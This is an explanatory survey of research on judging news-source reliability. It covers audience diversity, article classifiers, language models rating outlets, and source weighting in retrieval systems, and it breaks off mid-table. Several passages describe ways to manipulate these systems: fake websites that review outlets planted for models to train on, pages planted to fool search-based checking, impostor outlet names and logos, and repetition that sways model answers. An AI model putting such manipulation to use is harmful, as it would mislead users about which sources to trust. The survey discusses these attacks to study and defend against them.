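Platforms also know who visits a site. *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) tested whether sites that attract people from both political sides are more reliable. The study used browsing records for 6,890 Americans, collected between 2016 and 2019, and NewsGuard scores for 3,765 sites. Participants rated their own partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican).

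The researchers measured a site's diversity by the variance of its visitors' positions, which is the average squared distance from their mean. A site with equal numbers of 1s, 4s and 7s has a variance of 6, while one with equal numbers of 5s, 6s and 7s has a variance of 0.67. Oddly, a site read only by independents, who are all 4s, has a variance of 0, the same as one read only by strong Republicans.

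The number of visitors barely correlated with NewsGuard scores (r = 0.03). Audience diversity correlated at 0.38 after the researchers adjusted for the audience's average position. As a rough guide, if two sites have audiences with the same average position, the one with the more mixed audience would have the higher NewsGuard score about 62% of the time, which is better than chance but far too weak to rate a single site.

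The strength of the signal also depends on how audience diversity is calculated. The correlation fell to 0.22 when visitors were weighted by page views. Yamaya, Bhadani and colleagues tried five other measures of diversity in an earlier version of the study, *Political audience diversity and news quality*, and none correlated with NewsGuard scores when weighted by page views.

Audience diversity was much more informative for sites with mostly Republican audiences. For these sites, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity went with a NewsGuard score about 13 points higher, compared with about 3 points for sites with mostly Democratic audiences. This may be partly because the least reliable sites in the data mostly had strongly Republican audiences.

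A weak signal of reliability can still improve a ranking of many sites. Bhadani and colleagues hid some of the sites each person had visited and used a standard recommendation algorithm to predict them from the habits of similar people. The algorithm often recommended less reliable sites than the ones people had actually visited. When the researchers ranked sites with mixed audiences higher, the recommended sites were more reliable than the standard recommendations, the most popular sites or the sites people had chosen themselves. The improvement was largest for people who had been visiting the least reliable sites.

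The boosted recommendations predicted people's visits slightly less well, but the difference was statistically significant only for short lists, which matter because users pay most attention to the top of a list. The experiment was also a simulation in which the algorithm could recommend only sites that people had visited, so it can't show whether they would have clicked on the new recommendations or liked them.

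Expert ratings serve only as the benchmark, since anyone with the browsing data could calculate audience diversity without them. An attacker could use fake accounts to promote a site by making its audience look mixed, or to demote a rival by making its audience look one-sided. Platforms can detect such accounts more easily than outsiders can. Small sites are a harder problem because the study included only sites with at least 30 visitors in its sample, although a large platform would have data on many more sites. Bhadani and colleagues suggest that NewsGuard could use audience diversity to decide which unrated sites to review first.

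Other researchers have trained classifiers on an outlet's social media data or on how much its audience overlaps with those of other outlets. Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues report that combining such signals with article text worked better than using text alone. But platforms have since restricted access to their data, and the web traffic service Alexa, which supplied the audience figures, has shut down, so outsiders can't repeat these studies at scale. Platforms could still use the same signals internally. The classifiers also rely on experts for their training labels, and fake followers could distort the social media data.

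### Judging a site by its articles

A new site has few links and no known audience, but its articles can still be analysed. McElroy, de Oliveira and Brogly (2025), in *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024*, trained programs on 1.4 million articles from 579 sites. They labelled each article "high" or "low" depending on whether its site scored above or below the median in Lin and colleagues' ratings. A small language model that read only about the first 200 words of each article assigned the right label 87% of the time, with an AUC of 0.96. A simpler program that counted 194 linguistic features, such as word types and sentence structure, was right 74% of the time.

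The program may have learned to recognise sites rather than quality. There were about 2,400 articles per site, and McElroy and colleagues do not mention keeping a site's articles out of training when testing on that site. The program could therefore have identified the label from a recurring phrase or a reporter's name. The median score was also high, at 0.83, so an outlet scoring 0.82 counted as "low" although The New York Times scores only 0.86.

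As McElroy and colleagues say, their programs do not check whether an article is accurate. A publisher could therefore pass as reliable by writing false stories in the style of a good newspaper, which language models make easy. All the labels used to train and test the programs come from expert ratings.

The system that Eldifrawi and colleagues tested in 2026 checks facts by retrieving evidence from Google for each article and having a language model compare the article with it. The full system, which gives recent articles extra weight, matched MBFC's rating of low, medium or high credibility for 88.4% of 300 sites. Without that weighting, it matched 83.4%, or 15 fewer sites.

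A harder test used 60 sites whose articles had all appeared after the language model's release. Thirty of the sites were new, and the researchers trained the decision tree only on other sites. The system rated 55 of the 60 correctly, or 92%. With so few sites, the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 82% and 96%, but even 82% would be useful for sites with no reputation to look up.

The researchers also let the system use the number of links to each site and the design of its pages. The links had almost no effect on its ratings, and the design had none. The share of a site's articles that were factual and the share that were free of propaganda mattered most.

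Most of the mistakes involved sites with too few articles. The only Fox News article in the data was accurate and neutral, so the system rated the site high, while MBFC rated it low. The system had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article carried 71% of the weight, and a single error about it changed the site's rating. The researchers analyzed one part of the test and found no errors among sites with eight or more articles.

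Time weights also mean that a dishonest publisher could improve its rating quickly by publishing a batch of easy, accurate stories, such as sports results. Suppose a site published 20 false articles last year and 30 accurate ones this year. Weighting reduces the share of false articles from 40% to 25%, because last year's articles count half as much. Publishers might also be able to fool the system by planting pages on other sites to support a false story, because it gets its evidence from a web search.

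## Language models as raters of sources

Eldifrawi and colleagues' system has to collect a site's articles before rating it. A simpler method is to give a language model the site's name and ask how reliable the site is. Models train on a large part of the web, including what journalists, Wikipedia editors and rating services have written about well-known outlets, so the answer may mostly summarize the site's reputation.

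### Rating a site by its name

Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. To exclude defunct sites, they kept only the 7,523 sites in Lin and colleagues' composite that also appeared in a 2022 ranking of popular websites. Each prompt gave only a site's domain name and asked for a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, or −1 if the model had no information about the site. All nine models gave Reuters more than 0.9.

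Among models from the same company, larger ones more often declined to rate a site, usually a less popular one, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Only 3,077 sites (41%) received a score from all nine models. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found two common errors. Some models scored a site without having identified it, and some confused it with another organisation. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for aldf.org, the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

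On the 3,077 sites that every model scored, the models' ratings had an average correlation (ρ) of only 0.50 with the experts' ratings, ranging from 0.45 for the worst model to 0.55 for the best, GPT-4o. The models agreed with one another much more closely (ρ = 0.79).

The correlation of 0.50 may understate the models' accuracy, because many of the composite's scores are predictions of what missing raters would have said. If the composite correlated at 0.8 with the verdict of a full panel of experts, and its errors were unrelated to the models' errors, the models would correlate with the panel at 0.50/0.8, or about 0.63.

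### Shared errors

Since one model is mediocre, it is tempting to average several. The averaging formula used earlier for crowds shows how little this would help:

0.50 × √9 / √(1 + 8 × 0.79) = 0.55

Even the average rating from an unlimited number of similar models would correlate with the experts' ratings at only 0.50/√0.79, or 0.56. If the models shared nothing except their agreement with the experts, any two would correlate at 0.25, and the average of nine would correlate with the experts at 0.87.

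The table compares these models with two other groups. The first is a set of nine models, which *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) tested against journalism experts on Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. The second is the lay people in Resnick and colleagues' experiment who searched the web before rating an article. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

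| Raters | One rater with expert benchmark | Two raters with each other | Average of nine | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and Menczer's models | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Prama and Islam's models | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Lay people who searched | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The lay people rated articles instead of sites, and their ratings were compared with a single journalist's, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, one person who searched did about as well as one model, and nine such people would do far better than nine models because the people made different mistakes from one another. The Bangladesh figures are uncertain because they cover only 20 outlets. With that sample, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.74.

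The experts' scores don't explain most of the agreement among the models. If we remove the part of each model's ratings that those scores predict, two models still correlate at (0.79 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.72. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models learned from the same web pages. Some of the remaining agreement could be correct, for instance where all nine models had read about a site whose composite score was only a prediction. But comparing the models with expert ratings can't show whether they agree because they share accurate information or because they make the same mistakes.

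Shared training data would also make the ratings easier to attack. Yang and Menczer warn that someone could create fake websites that review news sources, in the hope that models will train on them. If several companies' models trained on the same fake reviews, comparing their answers would not reveal the manipulation.

### Reading the homepage

A model might do better if it could read the site. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable or unreliable, without defining either word. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the outlets reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

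The models recognised 85 to 97% of the unreliable outlets but often misclassified reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. A platform that hid every site Llama 4 Maverick rated unreliable would therefore hide about a third of the reliable ones.

MBFC had also rated 916 of the outlets. The models often matched more than 90% of its ratings for outlets with high or low credibility, but they disagreed about those with medium credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of these outlets unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more evenly divided. The models could only choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", and neither is correct for a medium-credibility outlet, so the result depends on how much credibility each model requires before it calls an outlet reliable.

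The models rated outlets only slightly better when they saw the homepage. Gemini's F1 score was 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, while GPT-4o mini's scores were 0.79 and 0.77. A homepage also shows the outlet's name, so even the higher scores may depend largely on what the models had already learned about the outlet.

Loru and colleagues then compared a model with lay people. They built a chain of programs using Gemini 2.0 Flash that chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion and gave a verdict. Fifty people in Rome followed the same steps. On the 27 Italian sites that both could assess, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. Gemini caught every unreliable site but often misjudged the reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the sites that the people called reliable.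 A rater that rejects most sites will catch nearly all the bad ones, so this result is weak evidence that Gemini judges sites better than people do.

### Using the experts' own questions

Experts reach a rating by answering narrower questions, and models can do the same. For *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 eighteen questions about each outlet. Twelve were about its stance on people and topics, such as Donald Trump and gun control, and six were about its factual reporting. A second program, trained on MBFC's labels, used the answers to grade the outlet's factuality as low, mixed or high. Its grades matched MBFC's for 80.6% of the test outlets. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for the grade directly, it matched MBFC's for 51%, less than the 57% they would have got by answering "high" every time.

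The researchers wrote these 18 questions themselves. They used MBFC's questions only for political bias, giving GPT-3.5 the rating service's definitions of left-wing and right-wing positions in 16 policy areas. The best program trained on the answers matched MBFC's label of left, centre or right for 93.5% of outlets. However, Llama 3 70B got 87.4% of these labels right from the outlet's name alone, compared with 56.5% of the factuality labels, which suggests that models have learned outlets' politics much better than their accuracy.

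Much of the improvement on factuality may have come from the second program, which learned where MBFC draws the line between grades from more than 3,000 of its labels. The program could also have learned that outlets with certain political positions usually get low grades, and so marked down accurate outlets with the same positions.

The method did worse on less popular outlets and on those outside the United States. When Eldifrawi and colleagues tested a version of it on their own 300 sites, most of the errors were on the 30 new ones. Yang and Menczer found no clear link between popularity and accuracy, probably because their models could leave unfamiliar sites unrated. Mujahid and colleagues' trained programs, by contrast, had to label every outlet.

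*Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) tested individual reliability criteria on individual articles. The researchers removed publisher and author names from 352 Italian articles, then put the same questions to GPT-4o and three human annotators. Most of the questions came from the Global Disinformation Index's criteria.

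GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators on whether an article attacks a person or group (κ = 0.71), but hardly at all on bias (κ = 0.21) or sensational language (κ = 0.17). GPT-4o was much more likely than the annotators to see a problem. They considered 188 articles completely neutral in tone, while GPT-4o considered only 84 neutral. Reducing the four possible answers to two raised the kappas for bias and sensational language to 0.48 and 0.55, mainly by ignoring differences of degree. All these figures somewhat overstate agreement, because they exclude articles on which the annotators disagreed with each other.

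A model could save analysts a lot of reading on criteria like the first. But Pratelli and colleagues left out ownership, funding and editorial policies because an article's text seldom reveals them. NewsGuard gives points for several disclosures of this kind.

### Political lean in the models' ratings

Experts also rate left-leaning sites higher, so a fair test of political bias in the models has to account for that. Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites whose leaning they could estimate from the party registration of the people who shared them on Twitter. For each site, they subtracted the experts' score from the model's. For seven of the nine models, this difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. This was not true of GPT-4 and o1-mini, although Yang and Menczer write in their abstract that all the models had a liberal bias.

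Loru and colleagues found that the models they tested also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. They suggest that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training data, so the models treat ordinary conservative journalism as suspect when it uses similar words. But right-leaning outlets have much lower NewsGuard scores on average, so the reliable ones may be closer to the cut-off, where even an unbiased rater makes more mistakes. This could also explain the difference. Comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with the same NewsGuard score would show how much of it remains.

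*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compares three open models with MBFC and the public. The table gives their rank correlations for the credibility of 27 American outlets. The public data come from a YouGov survey of how much each political group trusts those outlets.

| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
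| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| MBFC | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

MBFC's grades rise with Democrats' trust and fall with Republicans' trust, so a model that copied MBFC perfectly would also appear to favour the left. Wenzel Neves and colleagues conclude that models may have inherited their lean from the experts. That explanation is plausible for this comparison, but not for Yang and Menczer's result, because they had subtracted the experts' scores.

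The correlations with MBFC are far above Yang and Menczer's 0.50. All of these outlets are prominent enough to appear in a national survey, and MBFC rated each of them directly. For 20 German outlets, the correlations were even higher, from 0.86 to 0.93. In Germany, too, the models and MBFC agreed poorly with people who reject mainstream media.

Lean also depends on the country. Prama and Islam found that six of the nine models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, which they describe as left-leaning. The party governed Bangladesh until 2024, so the models might have favoured outlets close to the government for reasons unrelated to left and right.

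Instructions can change the political lean of a model's ratings. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning sites, and when told to identify as Democrats, all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics could therefore rate sources to match. They also averaged the ratings from Democratic, Independent and Republican versions of each model to imitate a politically balanced crowd, but the results were only marginally better or worse than those from the Independent version alone. The three versions of each model shared the same training, whereas real Democrats and Republicans bring different knowledge to a crowd.

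### Memory or judgment

MBFC's reviews are free to read, so models have probably been trained on them. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of rating services. MBFC's name appeared 88 times in roughly 7,500 answers from GPT-oss-120b, three times in Llama's answers and never in Mixtral's. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-oss-120b and Llama were trained on expert ratings. Mixtral may have been too, since a model can repeat a rating without naming the service it came from.

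*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) shows that an outlet's name can strongly affect a model's judgment of credibility. Liao and Cao made screenshots of identical articles, on subjects such as transport and public health, under the names of eight outlets. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, whether each page came from a credible news source. Counting only yes and no answers, the model's probability of answering "yes" was 99.8% under The New York Times's name and 1% under the National Enquirer's. Its ranking of the eight outlets closely followed MBFC's grades (ρ = 0.88), although with so few outlets the true correlation could be as low as 0.26.

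The researchers also wrote a well-sourced version and a suspicious version of the same story. Changing the source's name moved the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as changing the version did. They describe this as reputation overriding evidence, but they had asked about the source, and a sensible person would also keep trusting Reuters after one poor article. The result would be more worrying if they had asked whether the article was accurate.

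Loru and colleagues go further and argue that models match words and reputations, which only looks like judging sources. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia". As evidence, they cite the models' good results from web addresses alone, the words the models gave as reasons ("deep state" for unreliable sites, "local news" for reliable ones), and differences in how people and Gemini ranked the criteria.

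This evidence supports a narrower conclusion. An experienced editor could also rate Reuters without opening its website. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its verdict, which is also true of people. The differences in ranking partly favour the model. Both groups put factual accuracy first, but Gemini usually placed ownership transparency in its top three, while people often put it last and gave more weight to tone and writing style. Professional fact-checkers also look for a site's owner, and a dishonest site can easily imitate good writing. But Gemini may have been repeating advice about ownership from its training data without being able to apply it.

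Whether the method still works when the model can't rely on memory matters more than whether to call this judgment. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system is the best evidence that it does. It matched MBFC on 92% of the 60 sites with only new articles, although its language model, Llama 3.3, could not identify which sites the articles came from. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, rated the same sites from memory and matched MBFC on only 56%, where guessing would give 33%.

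The new sites don't fully explain GPT-5.5's low score. In a separate test on the larger collection, which was mostly established sites, it matched MBFC only 59% of the time, even with up to five articles per site. It may have ranked the sites sensibly but used different cutoffs for low, medium and high. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system had learned MBFC's cutoffs from 240 other sites, while GPT-5.5 had no such examples.

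Sites whose ratings have changed would give a more direct test of memory. Suppose MBFC downgrades 100 sites after a model's training ends, because their articles have become less accurate. A model that relies on memory would repeat the old ratings even when given the new articles, whereas one that assesses the articles should rate many of the sites lower.

Disagreements between raters would help show whose ratings a model is repeating. If a model agreed with MBFC on most of the sites that the fact-checkers rated far lower than MBFC did, such as Common Dreams, it would probably have learned from MBFC or from people who rely on it. Liao and Cao's model trusted the Daily Mail more than the Daily Mirror, while MBFC ranks the Mirror higher, so the model was at least not reproducing MBFC's ratings exactly.

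### Models that research a source

A model with web access could try lateral reading, but it might find MBFC's verdict, as many crowd workers found PolitiFact's. To prevent this, *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) excluded MBFC's website and every page linking to it. The models wrote a short background check on each outlet, covering matters such as ownership, funding, bias and failed fact checks. Schlichtkrull then measured how many of the facts in MBFC's review each background check contained.

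GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with Google search. The scoring method was imperfect, since MBFC's reviews scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. Many of the missing facts were also minor. In ten checks that Schlichtkrull examined, the most common omission was a name, such as the editor's, which might not affect a rating.

Newer models did little better. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) collected 21,921 web documents about 200 outlets and tested eight models with and without them. With the documents, GPT-5-mini's recall rose from 24.8% to 27.8%, but the share of facts it contradicted also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%. Mistral 7B's recall fell slightly. The documents included pages that MBFC had cited in its reviews, so the models missed most of MBFC's facts even with access to some of its evidence.

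These experiments probably underestimate what a current model could do. The documents came from fixed keyword queries rather than searches the models chose. A small separate program extracted passages from the documents, and the models revised their drafts one passage at a time. A fact-checker who finds that a source has an unfamiliar owner can look up that owner next, but the models could not.

Other tests measure which sources recent models cite. *SourceBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 cited better sources overall than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. In *NewsBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher average source-quality score than GPT-5.5 (81.5 against 74.3), but 41.1% of its answers contained a false claim, compared with 8.9% of GPT-5.5's. A model can cite good sources and still misreport them. Neither benchmark shows how well a model rates sources when asked.

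As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published large-scale audit in which a 2026 model investigates sources freely online and then rates them, so it is unknown whether such models still share most of their errors, whether web research reduces their political lean, or how often planted pages would fool them. Sites that MBFC or NewsGuard has already rated are the least useful for testing this, because looking up the existing rating takes less work than asking a model. A better test would use several hundred unrated sites, including new and foreign ones, and block the models from seeing the rating services' pages. Journalists from both political sides would rate the same sites without seeing the models' answers and check a sample of each site's articles for false claims.

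## Weighting sources when an AI system retrieves documents

AI assistants often answer factual questions by retrieval. A program searches the web or a private collection, ranks the passages it finds and puts the highest-ranked ones in the language model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. The system selects among sources even though nobody asks it to rate them. Standard retrieval ranks passages by relevance, meaning how closely they match the question, so a false article written around the exact question can rank above a careful one that mentions the subject in passing.

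Reliability can enter this process at four points:

- search: the system can skip sites with low ratings, or look at highly rated ones first
- ranking: it can combine a passage's relevance with the reliability of its source
- prompt: it can tell the model where each passage came from, or how reliable the source is
- conflict: it can give reliable sources more weight when passages disagree

A system that ranks passages by the reliability of their sources still has to account for relevance. Suppose a program multiplies a passage's relevance by its source's reliability, each scored from 0 to 1. A passage with relevance 0.9 from a site rated 0.5 scores 0.45 and falls behind a passage with relevance 0.6 from a site rated 0.9, which scores 0.54. That is an improvement if both passages answer the question, but not if only the more relevant one does. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented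 Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, measured the problem with 1,000 simulated sources. A system that consulted the four most reliable sources answered 69% of questions correctly, compared with 77% when it consulted the four most reliable sources that had something relevant.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds source reliability to the ranking, using scores that the researchers set by hand. The method did worse than ordinary ranking on some queries, and the test was too small to establish statistical significance. The researchers also did not test what happens if someone forges the label that identifies a passage's source.

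### Three weak sources against one strong one

Suppose a user asks whether a local factory has closed, and the system finds four relevant sites. A regional newspaper that is right about such things 90% of the time reports that the factory is still open. Three little-known sites, each right 60% of the time, report that it has closed. The sites work independently, and both answers were equally likely beforehand.

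A plain majority vote gives "closed", by three to one. The most accurate rule in this situation is to weight each source by the logarithm of the odds that it is right. If p is the probability that it is right,

weight = ln[p / (1 − p)]

| | Answer | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | open | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| Each small site | closed | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Three small sites together | closed | 3.4 to 1 | 1.22 |

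"Open" now wins by 2.20 to 1.22. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds that the factory is open are 9/3.4, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. It would take six small sites to outvote the newspaper. A site no better than a coin toss gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its report counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

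Fairly small errors in the ratings can reverse the result. If the system rated the small sites as right 70% of the time, their combined weight would be 2.54 and "closed" would win. "Closed" would also win if the system rated the newspaper at 75%, because the newspaper's weight would be only 1.10.

If all three small sites had reprinted the same press release, they should count as one site, and the odds in favour of "open" would rise to 6 to 1.

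The number of possible answers also affects the calculation. Suppose the user had asked in which of four years the factory opened, and wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three. A small site would then be 4.5 times as likely to name a given year if that year were right as if it were wrong (0.6 against 0.4/3). Three such sites that agreed would multiply the odds by 91, compared with 27 for the newspaper, so the system should prefer the small sites' answer. Their agreement is strong evidence because independent sites seldom choose the same wrong year by accident, but a single owner could easily make several sites give the same false answer.

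### What models do without any weights

Most systems put all the passages into the prompt and leave the model to resolve any conflict, rather than calculating a vote. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models do this in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave a model two real web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which passage its answer followed.

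In one experiment, adding scientific references to a passage, or making other changes of style that tend to impress people, had little effect on whether models followed it or made them less likely to do so. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made them much more likely to follow it, which publishers could easily exploit. But the models were GPT-4 and older or smaller systems, and they were given only the text, without web addresses, so the experiment did not test whether they would give more weight to a passage from Reuters. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found a related weakness in models of the same period, which favoured machine-written passages over retrieved ones even when the former were wrong. One reason was that the machine-written passages resembled the question more closely.

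Models can judge the same text differently when told who wrote it. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes a 2025 study in which Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models make 192,000 assessments of statements on 24 controversial topics. Without a named source, the models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When the researchers attributed the same statements to invented authors, agreement fell, most sharply when the author was "a person from China". Even the Chinese model DeepSeek marked such statements down, by as much as 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty.

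The usual effect was much smaller. Germani and Spitale's preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), plots the average scores for each nationality on an axis from only 0.8 to 1. The models also rated their agreement with an argument, which is different from judging whether a factual report is true.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a person, building or event, with each table attributed to a source. The subjects and sources were invented, so the models could not rely on memory. Most models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over individuals and social media accounts. All of them favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, so popularity served as a substitute for reliability.

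Repetition could reverse these preferences. The researchers set a government agency against social media accounts and presented the accounts' version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in the models' answers |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 34 points |
| One account, with the table shown twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 6 points |

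The models responded to how often they saw the text and hardly at all to how many people supported it. Instructing them to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not restore their original ranking of the sources. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model to give the same answer with and without repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training removed 79% of the repetition effect in one test and kept about 73% of the model's original preference for government sources over unattributed text.

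### Preferences for named outlets

Real outlets have reputations that models learn in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models two versions of a news story that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which met higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some outlets to others, and their preferences were similar. These preferences are not irrational, since the outlet's name was the only useful difference between the stories.

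Their tests on real articles are more worrying. When models chose among articles from AllSides, which collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events, the outlet's name influenced their choices more than the content did. The name's influence explained part of the leftward lean that earlier researchers had found in models' news recommendations. Telling the models to disregard the source made little difference.

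Some of the preferences were sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. A single reliability score for each source can't reflect that difference. But the models did not always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name and only 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that impostors could use names resembling those of trusted outlets.

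A copied logo might also sway a model. Liao and Cao's "Brand-as-Memory" found that changing an outlet's name on a screenshot transformed a model's verdict. When the study hid the name and showed only the logo, the model still ranked the outlets largely by reputation. Across seven models that read images, an outlet's name, logo or web address could outweigh the evidence in the article, while a named author, an appeal to authority in the text or the page's layout could not. The effect was stronger in larger models. Liao and Cao also located where the judgment forms in one network, and adjusting the signal there reduced the outlet's dominance over the article's content by 41%.

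In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 agents that ran their own searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. The agents included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each saw the same results in rotated order, so a site's position on the page could not explain how often it was picked. When two items met the same requirements, most agents picked Booking.com more often than average, and half avoided Expedia.

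The researchers then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. They counted only cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the agent preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the median agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

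The agents may have preferred certain sites partly because a search result seldom shows everything a buyer wants to know, and a site's name offers a clue. Supplying the missing information did reduce the preference. Training can also create the preference, because a model learns to choose a site if the better item usually comes from it in the training examples. None of this involved news, but a model rewarded for accurate answers could likewise learn to favor certain newspapers, and then follow a good one even when it is wrong.

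### Giving the model reliability scores

Developers can instead supply the weights. The easiest way is to write a score beside each passage, but models often use such labels badly. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 480 questions about recent news, using a mix of real articles and fake ones that supported a wrong answer, with all the fakes labelled as low in credibility. When three-quarters of the articles were fake, Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels and 32% with them. The labels lowered the score of the much larger Llama 2 70B from 43% to 28%.

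Pan and colleagues therefore trained models to use the labels. They took about 15,000 examples in which each passage was labeled high, medium or low, and had GPT-3.5 write explanations that used those labels to reach the correct answer. After training on these, Mistral 7B answered 61% of the news questions correctly. The training labels rated relevance, but the model could apply what it had learned to labels for reliability. The labels in the test identified every fake, and no rating service could supply labels that accurate.

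*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes how the model processes the documents. A language model contains many "attention heads", components that determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers used 100 examples to find the heads that contributed most to wrong answers when documents were false. In those heads, they multiplied the attention each document received by its credibility score, rescaled so that the most credible document in the prompt got 1 and the least credible got 0.

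The table gives the percentage of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly on two standard sets of general-knowledge questions. Except in the last row, any scores came from GPT-3.5.

| What the model received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 20.6 | 55.7 |
| Four Wikipedia passages | 33.1 | 64.3 |
| The same, plus one false article | 16.0 | 36.8 |
| With scores written in the prompt | 24.2 | 49.5 |
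| With low-scoring documents removed | 26.6 | 57.7 |
| With attention adjusted | 30.7 | 62.2 |
| With attention adjusted, using perfect scores | 36.9 | 64.4 |

When one of five articles was false, the model did worse than it would have with no documents. Adjusting its attention recovered most of the loss. Using GPT-3.5's reliability scores instead of perfect ones lowered performance by 6.2 points on one set and 2.2 on the other. Across all three models tested, the drop ranged from 0.8 to 8.5 points.

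Much of the benefit came from having scores at all, because with GPT-3.5's scores, adjusting attention beat removing low-scoring documents by only 1.4 to 4.5 points. Pan and colleagues also argue against removing documents, since a system that relies on imprecise scores can discard useful information. But they compared their trained model with untrained ones, so the training could explain the difference.

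The rescaling in Deng and colleagues' method can give a reliable document no weight. If three documents score 9, 9 and 8 out of 10, the third gets a weight of 0 in the selected heads. The perfect-score results may also overstate the method's performance, because some of the false articles revealed the correct answer by denying it by name, for instance by saying that Einstein and not Röntgen won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

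More recent systems usually have a model score the documents. *ReliableRAG* (2026) scores whole documents and single facts extracted from them on a scale from 0 to 10, which could help when an unreliable site reprints accurate text. In a preliminary experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), a model was asked to assess the trustworthiness of documents before rewriting its answers. This raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, only from 85.03 to 85.19.

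### Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Hwang and colleagues' system sets source weights without expert ratings. It runs the same question through the model once for each source, using only that source's documents, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then uses a form of truth discovery over a set of test questions to estimate the correct answers and each source's reliability together. The weights increase linearly with estimated reliability, which is a simpler rule than using the logarithm of the odds.

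In one simulation, nine sources were each right either 90% or 10% of the time. A plain majority vote did much worse once more than four sources were right only 10% of the time, while the weighted vote still did well. But if most of the sources gave the same false answers, they would look like the reliable ones.

The researchers also tried the method on two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The system checked each claim against the top 20 results from Google News. The last column shows the score for always giving the more common verdict, calculated from the number of true and false claims.

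| | Claims | True claims | Estimated by the system | Correct verdicts | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% | 94.9% | 83.5% |
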